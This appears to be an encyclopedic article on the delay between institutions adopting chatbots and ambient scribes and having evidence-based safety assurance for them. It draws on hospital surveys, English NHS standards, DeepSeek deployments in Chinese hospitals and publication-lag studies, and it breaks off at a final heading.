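# Safety assurance lag in the institutional use of chatbots

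## What assurance is and how its delay can be measured

Safety assurance lag is the time an institution spends using a system before someone accountable has judged, based on evidence, that it is safe enough for that use. The idea applies to any technology, but it has become pressing with chatbots, which schools, hospitals and offices adopted for daily work within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A chatbot (also called conversational AI) is software that answers in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous bodies of text to predict what comes next. As a result, they can explain fractions, summarise a consultation or draft a letter, though they weren't designed specifically for any of these jobs. This generality makes them easy to adopt, but it also means that a model has no particular purpose to be tested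 against until someone puts it to use.

In a school, the chatbot may arrive inside software that pupils already have. Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) carries a parliamentary question about whether schools and parents are told about AI features in Google Workspace for Education, and consent to them, before primary pupils get access. The minister, Olivia Bailey, replied that any use of AI by pupils needs careful assessment of its benefits and risks. In a hospital, a common case is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor does not converse with it, but it uses the same kind of model as a chatbot. A hypothetical office example is an insurer whose claims staff use an assistant to summarise letters and draft replies.

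Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home chooses the product, can stop using it, and mostly bears the consequences. When an institution uses a chatbot, it makes that choice for its pupils, patients or claimants, and it owes them a duty of care. They may not know that AI is involved. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that patients are often unaware that AI plays any part in their care. The institution cannot always transfer its duty to the company that sold the tool. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns health service organisations that they may still be liable for claims that arise from an AI product, particularly where the law does not let them delegate their duty of care to the patient.

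### Evaluation and assurance

An evaluation tests or studies how a system behaves or what effect it has. Assurance is a judgement, backed by reasoning and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and someone is accountable for that judgement. People often use the two words interchangeably, which causes much confusion.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes assurance as confidence, based on justified beliefs about a system and its environment, that the system will work as required and not cause harm. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition also covers both the system and its environment. It describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Safety therefore cannot be judged without specifying the application and the environment.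 The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the process into measuring, evaluating and communicating, so evaluation is only one part of assurance.

The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* compares a clinical safety case to the discussion section of a research paper. The discussion includes the results, but its writer must also argue what they mean.

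Suppose a hospital tests an AI scribe and gets this result: it left out a medicine in one note out of 200. The hospital then has to assess the evidence by asking whether those 200 notes resemble the ones its own clinics produce. It also has to decide whether one omission in 200 is tolerable, given that a tired doctor reads each note before signing it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging AI systems in use, separates the result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision. This separation is useful because two hospitals could accept the same result and reasonably decide differently.

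*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt AI agents, lists what an assurance requirement should contain: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. For the insurer's assistant, "the assistant is accurate" would lack nearly all of these.

### Who answers for what

An institution's use of a chatbot usually involves three parties. The developer trains the model, the supplier sells a product that runs on it, and the institution uses the product. One company can be both developer and supplier, as Google is in the Workspace case.

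The developer's release tests come first, examining what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The developer is responsible for the model itself. The most serious harms get the most formal treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, includes a table of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks focus on dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere's also covers harm in ordinary use, such as discriminatory outputs. None of the twelve frameworks lists tutoring or clinical notes among its risks.

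The supplier then tests the product. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards for England, updated in January 2026, suppliers should state what a product is for and which learners it suits, test it with a realistic range of users, and test new versions or models before release. Some of the standards concern matters further up the supply chain, and the supplier that deals with the school must vouch for those too. The school may receive a declaration that the product meets the standards. Teachmate (2026), a company that reports having more than 380,000 educators and 2,300 schools as users, published a table stating how it meets each standard. Such a table is useful, but a school that relies on it alone is trusting the supplier's assessment of its own work.

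The institution is responsible for local evaluation, which means testing on its own data, with its own users, in its own workflow. England's health service has the most explicit division of safety work between manufacturer and institution. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer prepares one safety case under the DCB0129 standard, which every customer can reuse. Each organisation that deploys the product must then assess its own deployment under a companion standard, DCB0160, and a clinician trained in digital safety must carry out the assessment. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* guidance, the manufacturer's report also identifies the risk controls that the manufacturer has transferred to the hospital, which the hospital must then put in place.

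The hospital then has to decide whether to approve a scribe. NHS England keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the entries are complete and endorses none of the suppliers. Suppliers must also meet the requirements throughout any pilot, which may last up to four months. Some scribes are outside the device regulator's remit. NHS England's letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), confirms that some scribes which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices, and that the health service organisation remains responsible for safe deployment. In a school, the head or the trust that runs the school decides whether to approve a product.

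The supplier and the institution share responsibility for monitoring, the continued checking of a system in use. The hospital should collect and analyse its own data, independently of the manufacturer's. AHRQ tells American hospitals to compare a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures and with the first validation. The 2026 letter adds that hospitals should secure rights to monitor performance and manage changes throughout the contract, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

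### Why a pass does not carry over

A child using a chatbot tutor for eight-year-olds might type in 27 × 4 and get back the full working and the answer, 108. This reply would pass any test for general harm. But the Department for Education expects a learner-facing product not to give full solutions by default. It should start with hints and show the whole solution only after the child has made a genuine attempt. The reply therefore fails as tutoring, and repeating the developer's tests for general harm would not expose the problem, because they don't check how the chatbot teaches.

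The same advice can be safe for one reader and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models of that year. They had another language model score its safety from 1 to 7, first with no information about the person asking and then with a profile that a professional had written. Without the profile, the advice scored 5, or safe. For highly vulnerable people, identical advice scored 3, or somewhat unsafe. Adding the personal details that users say they would disclose did not close the gap. The researchers did not formally validate the scoring model against human experts, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size. The finding still bears directly on institutions, because they can know things about their users that a developer cannot. A school, for example, knows which of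 its pupils have special educational needs.

The product also changes the model's behaviour. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test in which the same scaffold (the layer of instructions and software around a model) raised one model's score on one dimension to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A supplier that wants its tutor to sound friendly could make this kind of change after the developer has finished testing.

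The earlier tests are still useful. A hospital does not need to repeat a developer's work on weapons, and would do it badly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats evidence about the model as one component of assurance for the whole system, which seems right. An institution can reuse the developer's evidence, but it cannot adopt the developer's verdict on the model as a verdict on its own system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for the mistake of reading a narrow result as proof of broader safety, though this can happen without any intent to deceive.

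### Lag, coverage and version gap

Three quantities describe how far assurance trails use, and all of them can sit on one timeline.

If a system goes into use on date *u*, and assurance for that use first exists on date *a*, the assurance lag is *a* − *u*. Coverage is the share of systems in use that the institution has assessed. The version gap is the difference between the evaluated model version and the version now in use, measured in releases or in time since the change.

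A hypothetical primary school shows how they interact. It uses five AI products and has assessed only one of them, a lesson planner, by the start of the school year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Pupils start using a maths tutor that runs on model version A |
| November 2025 | Teachers test the tutor with two classes |
| 12 January 2026 | The supplier moves the tutor to version B |
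| 2 March 2026 | The head signs an assessment based on the November tests |
| 23 March 2026 | Teachers finish repeating the tests on version B, and the head confirms the assessment |

On 2 March coverage rises from one product in five to two in five, and the lag is 26 weeks if the head's sign-off on version A ends it. By then the children have been using version B for seven weeks, so the version gap is one release. If assurance has to cover the system actually in use, the lag is 29 weeks. This stricter count seems better, though the school need not repeat everything after every update. Someone does need to look at what changed and judge whether the old evidence still holds.

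The lag has no final value for a system that nobody ever assesses, so an average over completed assessments leaves out the worst cases and understates the delay. Coverage includes those cases, but it gives a tool that one secretary uses the same weight as a tutor for 300 children, and it doesn't measure the quality of the assessments. The starting date can also be hard to determine. If a supplier switches a feature on by default, or staff use a chatbot without approval, use begins before the institution has decided anything.

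The share of tools that have been assured can at least be counted. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and received counts covering 14,747 deployments of digital tools of all kinds, not only chatbots. Where organisations supplied data on assurance, 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases and 70.1% had none on record. The average organisation had fully assured 34.7% of its tools, about twice the pooled figure, which suggests that organisations with many tools had assured a smaller share of them. A missing document means that nobody could produce the judgement when asked, though the product may still have been tested.

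### Negative lag and the comparison with medicines

The lag is negative when assurance comes before ordinary use begins. This is the rule for new medicines, because a company must run trials and satisfy a regulator before it may sell a drug. The licence covers only stated uses, so approval for adults with one disease does not extend to children or to other diseases, much as a pass for a general-purpose model does not extend to a tutor.

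The English health service's rules require the same order for software. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, an organisation must not buy a digital tool without the manufacturer's safety case or deploy it without its own. The lag should therefore never be positive, but their figures show how far practice departs from this. Sources differ on how binding the rules are. The researchers call them legal requirements, whereas NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the current duty on health bodies as one to "have regard to" the standards, with a stronger duty to comply likely to come in future revisions. The review also acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address newer technologies, including AI and ambient scribes. A hospital could therefore hold both safety cases without having examined some of the risks particular to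 a scribe.

The comparison with medicines does not hold for versions. A tablet that a pharmacist dispenses today has the same active ingredient as the tablet in the trial, and the manufacturer cannot quietly alter it, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or screen. Early testing therefore has a drawback for chatbots that it does not have for drugs. A hospital that finishes assessing a scribe a year before first use will record a lag of minus one year, but if the supplier changes the model twice in that year, the hospital will start with a version gap of two releases and have to work out how much of its evidence still applies.

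## Surveys of adoption, testing and guidance

American hospitals have the most thorough survey data on how institutions use and test AI. Each year the American Hospital Association sends an information technology questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital, who is asked to pass it to whoever knows the hospital's systems best. The *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) covers generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images. This category includes both chatbots and ambient scribes.

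Two national analyses draw on these questionnaires. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used answers from April to September 2024. Of 4,376 non-federal general acute care hospitals, 51.5% responded, and 2,174 answered the questions on AI. Among these, 31.5% used generative AI inside their electronic health record (EHR) software. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used answers from April to October 2025. The response rate was 55%, and the analysis covered 2,203 hospitals. Of these, 77% used generative AI of some kind, and 32% ran a chatbot for patients.

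Nearly half the hospitals did not reply in either year. The researchers gave extra weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that seldom responded, based on size, ownership, region and similar traits. This corrects for a shortage of small rural hospitals, for example, but not for any greater willingness to reply among hospitals that are keen on AI.

### How fast hospitals adopted generative AI

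The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated into the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The overall 2025 figure of 77% is not comparable with the 2024 figure because it also includes the 16% of hospitals that used generative AI only outside the EHR, which the 2024 measure did not count.

The distinction also makes the rise look less surprising. In 2024 another 24.7% of hospitals planned to start using EHR-integrated generative AI within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. The 61% figure is slightly above that, so hospitals did roughly what they had said they would do. Richwine and colleagues write that adoption in 2025 far exceeded the projection, but they use the 77% figure. Adoption was still very fast, and the researchers note that generative AI has spread more quickly than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when large federal payments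 encouraged hospitals to buy them.

Ambient scribes account for much of this, with 73% of hospitals using AI to document consultations. Hospitals also used it to generate messages to patients (42%) and discharge summaries (34%). The 32% figure for patient-facing chatbots is harder to interpret because the questionnaire lists them as a generative use without defining them. A hospital could tick the box for a chatbot that gives directions to the car park or for one that discusses chest pain, and the two need very different evidence of safety.

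Hospitals with at least one generative AI use reported an average of 4.1 of the eight listed uses. A typical adopter therefore has about four separate judgements to make, even if all four tools use the same model. A count of hospitals does not show this, and it also mixes trials with routine use, since the 2025 question was about what a hospital was "currently applying". The American Hospital Association (2026) has since added follow-up questions on whether six particular tools, which do not include patient-facing chatbots, are in routine use or still being piloted.

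Generative AI has also reached hospitals with little experience of checking AI. Most of that experience comes from predictive AI, which estimates the likelihood of events such as sepsis or falls. In 2025, 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they had no current predictive models to practise evaluating. Small rural hospitals with "critical access" status were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for their other characteristics, but the gap for generative AI was small and not statistically significant. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found in the 2024 data that critical access hospitals were less likely to evaluate their predictive models locally. Smaller hospitals therefore appear to have caught up with larger ones faster in using generative AI than in their capacity to test AI.

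### Did hospitals that evaluate more adopt later?

Everson and colleagues came closest to measuring the relationship between testing and speed. The 2024 questionnaire asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias, and monitored after the models went into use, in each case using their own data. The researchers counted a practice only if it covered most or all of a hospital's models, then compared the number of practices with the hospital's position on generative AI inside the EHR.

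| Practices covering most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive AI | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

The main comparison leaves out the table's last column and covers only hospitals that were already using generative AI or planned to within a year. Among these, hospitals with all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with one (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6), after adjusting for hospital size, ownership, EHR supplier and other characteristics. The unadjusted gap is much wider. By the table's figures, about 78% of hospitals with one practice were already using it, compared with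 50% of those with all three.

One could read this as careless hospitals rushing ahead while careful ones held back, but the top row of the table doesn't fit. More than half of the hospitals with no practice were late adopters, with no plan to use generative AI within a year. In the adjusted analysis, hospitals with one practice were 23.3 points more likely than those with none to be using generative AI or about to. The earliest users were mostly hospitals that had some capacity to evaluate AI, and those that evaluated least were often not adopting at all. (The "none" row may also include hospitals that had tested some of their models, since a practice that covered only a few did not count.)

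Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals planning to start within a year fell into two groups, one with little experience of evaluation and another that had the technical ability to adopt but wanted stronger evidence first. This seems plausible, but the same pattern would appear if hospitals that insist on evaluating everything simply had a backlog, so that new tools had to wait. In either case, assurance takes time, and the hospitals that do more of it start later.

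The survey cannot establish the cause because it covers each hospital at only one point in time. The comparison group is also small, at under a tenth of the hospitals with predictive AI. Hospitals in a chain do not always decide separately. Among for-profit hospitals, 6.5% already used generative AI and 51.4% planned to within a year, which looks more like a few head offices scheduling rollouts than hundreds of hospitals deciding independently. The analysis adjusts for ownership and for whether a hospital belongs to a chain, but not for which chain.

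Hospitals' use of generative AI was linked more strongly to their EHR supplier than to evaluation. Among hospitals that used generative AI or soon would, those that used predictive AI from their EHR supplier were 22.4 percentage points more likely to have already started than those that got their predictive models only from elsewhere.

A more basic limit is that all the evaluation questions in this analysis concerned predictive AI. A hospital that had checked its sepsis model for accuracy and bias was able to run such a check, but it might still have switched on an ambient scribe without one. The two tools also need different checks. Staff can compare a sepsis model's score with what happened to the patient, whereas a scribe writes prose that can omit facts, invent them or reverse their meaning with a misplaced "not". The 12.1-point difference is evidence about the habits of hospitals that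 adopted early, and only indirect evidence about the safety of what they adopted.

### What hospitals mean by testing

Even for predictive AI, the share of hospitals that test their models depends on how much testing is required to count. In 2024, according to ONC, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Everson and colleagues, using the same survey but a somewhat larger group of hospitals, found that 65.6% evaluated most or all models for accuracy. A reader could therefore truthfully quote 82%, 71% or 66% as the share of hospitals that check their predictive AI for accuracy.

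For each kind of evaluation, between 15% and 21% of hospitals answered "don't know", even though the replies came from the person each hospital considered best informed about its technology. If this person doesn't know whether the models have been checked for bias, the doctors using them probably don't either, though a clinical department may have checked them without the technology office knowing.

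The 2025 questionnaire was the first to ask the same questions about generative AI. It asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and after implementation. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers, which would bear more directly on assurance lag than anything in the two national analyses. The American Hospital Association repeated the question in 2026 and also asked about the use of agentic AI, which completes tasks such as scheduling by itself.

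When those answers appear, they will give a rough measure of coverage but not of the lag. The form has no space for the dates when a tool was introduced and evaluated, so a hospital that tested a scribe before launch can give the same answers as one that tested it a year after. It also doesn't record the model version, so the answers can't be used to measure the version gap. The form sets no standard for passing an evaluation. Its example of accuracy in generative AI is the "usefulness of generated text", but a doctor could find a note useful even if it omitted an allergy.

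Health systems that evaluate AI before deployment may lack a dedicated environment for testing it. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports on a smaller survey of health system leaders by the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large Pennsylvania health system, and KLAS Research, a healthcare technology research firm. In the survey, 92% of organisations evaluated AI from outside suppliers before deployment, while 44% had a dedicated platform or other environment for testing it. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* adds that 93% had deployed such AI.

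These percentages come from about two dozen people. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports a sample of 25 executives, while Fierce Healthcare reports 27 leaders. Both may be right if two people skipped some questions, since 93% fits 25 out of 27 and 92% fits 23 out of 25. The 44% is 11 out of 25. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, and nothing suggests that these leaders were chosen at random. UPMC also has an interest in the result, because it developed a platform for testing AI and promotes it alongside the findings.

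The leaders' descriptions of their testing are more informative than the percentages. Some ran formal test cases with the supplier and required a sign-off. Others ran a limited pilot, tried the tool in a sandbox (a copy of the system cut off from real patients), or compared its output with human work, such as by having a person and the AI assign billing codes to the same record. Some said testing was difficult when the AI was built into a supplier's platform or when they could not easily run it on their own data. If 23 organisations tested before deployment and 11 had a dedicated testing environment, at least 12 tested without one.

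Their tests were not necessarily poor. A team of doctors checking 200 draft notes against recordings needs no special platform, and might find more than an automated test on a cloud server. But a pilot with real patients differs from the other methods because the tool is already in use. A hospital that runs a three-month pilot, finds no serious problems and then approves the tool can truthfully report that it tested before deployment. Unless it made a separate judgement before the pilot began, though, its first patients had three months of care involving a tool that nobody had yet judged safe for them.

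Oskrochi and colleagues found both safety cases for 17.3% of English deployments, which suggests that asking for documents gives a less positive picture than asking for opinions. The two countries have different rules and the English figure is not specific to AI, so the gap between it and the American figure of 92% does not show how much American leaders exaggerate. Still, a leader can answer yes to "do you test?" after a demonstration and a short trial, whereas a request for a safety case can be met only by producing the document.

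### Governance and guidance

Several surveys cover governance instead, meaning the committees, policies and approval processes that are supposed to make testing happen. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a survey of health system finance chiefs in the second quarter of 2025. In it, 70% reported some type of AI governance process, up from 41% in 2024, but only half said they had sufficient resources for implementing AI tools. "Some type" is a low bar, and finance chiefs are less likely to know whether a committee has ever rejected anything than whether it exists.

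Hospitals often make several parties accountable for evaluating predictive AI. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals using it named more than one accountable party, and a quarter named four. The most common answer was a dedicated committee or task force, at 66%, and just 3% named nobody from ONC's list. Several layers of scrutiny can catch more errors, as ONC suggests by comparing the arrangement with risk control in banks, but they can also leave each party assuming that another has done the work. ONC did not ask who gives the final approval, so its data can't show whether either is happening.

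An organisation also needs to know which AI tools it uses. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on using AI to write health software, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for inventorying their AI and tracing its origins. Only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days. These figures are second-hand, and the audit figure measures confidence rather than performance, so they deserve less weight than the national surveys. If they are roughly right, many hospitals would struggle to calculate their own coverage because they lack a reliable count of their AI tools.

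Guidance for staff and users is distinct from assurance, though the two are easily confused. A school might tell pupils to declare any chatbot they used for an essay, and an insurer might forbid staff to paste claimants' names into one. Both would report in a survey that they have a policy. These rules might reduce cheating and protect privacy, but neither requires anyone to check whether the school's maths chatbot gives away answers or whether the insurer's assistant omits a deadline when it summarises a letter. It would be welcome if more institutions had guidance, but that could happen without any more products being safe for their use.

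### Use that nobody approved

All of these questions assume that the institution chose the tool. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of practising nurses, contrasts clinical systems that an organisation selects and manages with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which any nurse can open without asking anyone. When nurses do this, the hospital has no launch date from which to measure the lag.

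Data on this unsanctioned use are poor. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by Imprivata, which sells software for controlling who has access to hospital systems. Imprivata benefits if hospitals worry about uncontrolled access, which is a reason to treat the figure cautiously but not to dismiss it. The larger problem is that the survey counts organisations, so one with a single unapproved tool in a back office counts the same as one where hundreds of nurses consult a public chatbot on every shift. The figure is some evidence that unapproved use is common, but it does not show how much care is affected.

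Unsanctioned use also distorts the other surveys. The person who completes the hospital questionnaire can report only the tools they know about. If staff use others, actual adoption is higher than reported, and the share of tools evaluated is lower. A hospital could assess its ten approved tools and report that it had evaluated every tool, while its nurses used an eleventh to draft handover notes.

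## Published research set against actual deployment

Surveys depend on what institutions report about their own testing, whereas anyone can check a published study and compare its date with the date institutions began using the system. Researchers have made this comparison for DeepSeek, a family of large language models from a Chinese company of the same name. The models spread through China's leading hospitals in early 2025.

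Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements that they had installed DeepSeek. They also searched two research databases for studies that had tested it on clinical cases. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals, and 27 studies. DeepSeek's developer lets anyone download, adapt and commercially use its models for free, and at least 37 of the deployments ran privately rather than through an outside cloud service. A hospital that builds its own tool this way takes on much of the supplier's job, including product testing.

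### How far research trailed the hospitals

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release | Days since first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | DeepSeek's release, as the researchers date it | 0 | |
| 10 February | First hospital announces its deployment | 26 | 0 |
| 28 February | First study appears | 44 | 18 |
| 10 March | Hospitals have announced 37 deployments, in 33 hospitals | 54 | 28 |
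| 1 June | 7 of the 27 studies have appeared | 137 | 111 |
| 28 June | Last search for announcements and studies | 164 | 138 |

The first study came 18 days after the first hospital's announcement, but only two studies appeared before April, and 20 of the 27 came out after May. When the first 37 deployments were in place, about three-quarters of the studies were still at least 83 days from publication. The true delays may be longer, because the researchers dated each deployment by its first announcement and staff may have started using the system earlier.

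None of these intervals is the assurance lag, because a study is only an evaluation, not an assurance judgement. The 27 studies could not easily have supported such a judgement either, since none tested a system as a hospital had installed it, although two had an author from one of the 100 hospitals. On the published record alone, the first hospital's lag had reached 138 days by the last search and was still growing. An unpublished assessment by the hospital could have ended the lag earlier or made it negative.

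In announcing the 58 deployments, hospitals mentioned an assessment before use for 21 (36%), gave results for 13 (22%), and mentioned any risks and countermeasures for 5 (9%). No hospital described its test data, its method or how it calculated its scores. For 32 deployments, the hospital did not name the version of DeepSeek, so outsiders could not work out the version gap.

These figures are limited because a hospital may have tested DeepSeek without saying so. Jiang and colleagues could read only what hospitals had chosen to announce. Hospitals are unlikely to publish validation reports in WeChat posts, and confidentiality agreements may have kept some details private. The researchers nevertheless believe that most of the hospitals installed DeepSeek without a comprehensive assessment, because so little time had passed since its release. This is plausible for a hospital that started after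 26 days but less so for one that started in May, and even an early adopter could have run a quick, narrow test.

However, the researchers describe hospitals as under competitive pressure to look technologically advanced, which gave the hospitals a reason to publicise any test that went well. The 36% figure probably underestimates the share of deployments that had some test beforehand, and probably overestimates the share that had a test good enough to support an assurance judgement.

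### What hospitals used and what researchers tested

More studies would have helped only if they had covered the right uses.

| Use | Hospital deployments (of 58) | Published studies (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 35 (60%) | 8 (30%) |
| Clinical documentation | 29 (50%) | 0 |
| Coordinating appointments | 28 (48%) | 0 |
| Recommending treatment or medicines | 23 (40%) | 7 (26%) |
| Hospital administration | 13 (22%) | 0 |
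| Educating patients | 6 (10%) | 12 (44%) |
| Training medical trainees | 3 (5%) | 6 (22%) |

Half the deployments were meant to help write clinical records, but no study tested that use. Researchers most often tested patient education, which few hospitals mentioned, perhaps partly because it is easier to test. A researcher can type in common questions and ask a few specialists to grade the answers, but testing record-writing requires access to real consultations or records. The mismatch matters less for appointments, where most errors are inconvenient rather than dangerous.

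Hospitals reported that DeepSeek's diagnoses were 90% to 100% accurate, while studies that compared its diagnoses with a known correct answer found accuracy of 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have exaggerated or had easier cases, but nobody can tell without knowing their methods. The studies are also an imperfect benchmark, because most used simulated cases and the median study had only 21 cases. Even if a study of that size found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

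### The wider medical literature

Thin early evidence on DeepSeek was to be expected because it was new, but research on language models in medicine as a whole has had more time. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 set the model exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19, or about one in 243, were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. Such trials assign the tool at random and then follow what happens, which makes them the best design for finding out whether the tool changes anything. At least a quarter of all studies had samples smaller than 30.

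The many exam-style studies cannot make up for the shortage of trials. They can show that a model can name the right drug for a condition, but not whether a busy doctor notices when it names the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also found that the model outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons and that the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was, so a good exam result is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a clinic.

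The number of trials is now rising quickly. In November 2024, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models in medicine*, found only 5 published trials, with 22 more under way. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomised trials published by 3 April 2026, with 24,150 participants in total. Their count isn't directly comparable with the 19, because 17 of the 74 reports (one trial produced two) were of trials that used written case descriptions instead of real patients.

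Research still doesn't closely follow use. Most American hospitals used AI to document consultations in 2025, yet only 12 of the 74 trial reports concerned documentation or administration. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) sorted 11,628 medical entries in the PubMed database into 14 domains. The smallest, with 54 entries, was summarising medical dialogue, which is roughly what an ambient scribe does, though some scribe studies may be in other domains. Studies in this domain were relatively strong, as about 9% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared with 2.5% of the whole collection.

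### Publication delay and the version gap

Researchers need time to test a model and write up the results, and then they wait for a journal to publish them. By the time hospital staff read the paper, the hospital may be using a later version of the model.

*Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (McCullum, Agassi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared language models with human experts and found that 54% of the models in them had been discontinued. This does not mean that half the studies were obsolete, because the review counted each model once, whether it appeared in one paper or hundreds. The 54% also includes models that had only been renamed, as when Google's Bard became Gemini.

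Newer measurements distinguish models that have a successor from models that have been withdrawn. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, most of them about health. The newest model in each was a median of 15.6 months old at publication. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Withdrawal before publication is much rarer. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted each mention of a specific model in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 2.9% of mentions, the developer had already withdrawn the model when the paper came out, and in 42% it had done so or was due to within two years. A hospital can therefore usually repeat a published test on the same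 model when the paper comes out, but often cannot two years later.

Slow peer review, which McCullum and colleagues blame, is only part of the explanation. Across 545 journal articles with usable dates, Gabashvili found that the model studied was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the paper. The journal then took a median of 137 days to publish it. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. Some of the time before the journal received a paper may have been spent at other journals that rejected it, but this can't be determined from the dates.

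Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials lag because of the models researchers choose to test, not because trials take a long time. They found that 62% of trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Among studies of families still in development, the models tested in trials were no older than those in other studies.

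Their data do not quite support this conclusion. A team that began a trial of GPT-3.5 in 2023, when many people were using it, and published in 2025 would be counted as studying a discontinued family only because the trial took two years. The comparison within current families also rests on just 22 trials. The researchers grouped papers that named only "ChatGPT" with those that named GPT-3.5, so some of these trials may have used a newer model. Choice of model probably matters, and a team could pick the newest one available when it registers its trial, but the researchers don't separate the effect of choice from that of delay.

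Literature reviews add a further delay. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) was published in August 2026 but covers studies only up to July 2025, and 70 of its 71 studies tested ChatGPT. The DeepSeek review appeared 160 days after its last search.

Institutions don't always use the newest version, though. A hospital that installed DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025 and never changed it would have no version gap with a study of R1 published that June. Another hospital, whose supplier updates its chatbot automatically, could be several releases ahead of the same study. Often nobody can calculate the gap because the paper doesn't clearly identify the version. Ko and colleagues found that only 17 of 74 trial reports fully identified it, though by a demanding standard that also covered matters such as whether the version had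 changed during the trial.

Education research has a similar problem, at least when pooled with other fields. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used an index of general capability to compare the model in each paper with the most capable public model at the time of the test, so the gap does not include any publication delay. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers did not give the date of their tests, so the audit estimated it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Research clearly trails the best models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

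The pooled figures can't show how far research on schools lags behind. They also measure distance from the best model available, and a maths tutor may run on a smaller, cheaper one. A study of that model could describe what pupils use even if the model is far behind the best one.

### Are old results a lower bound?

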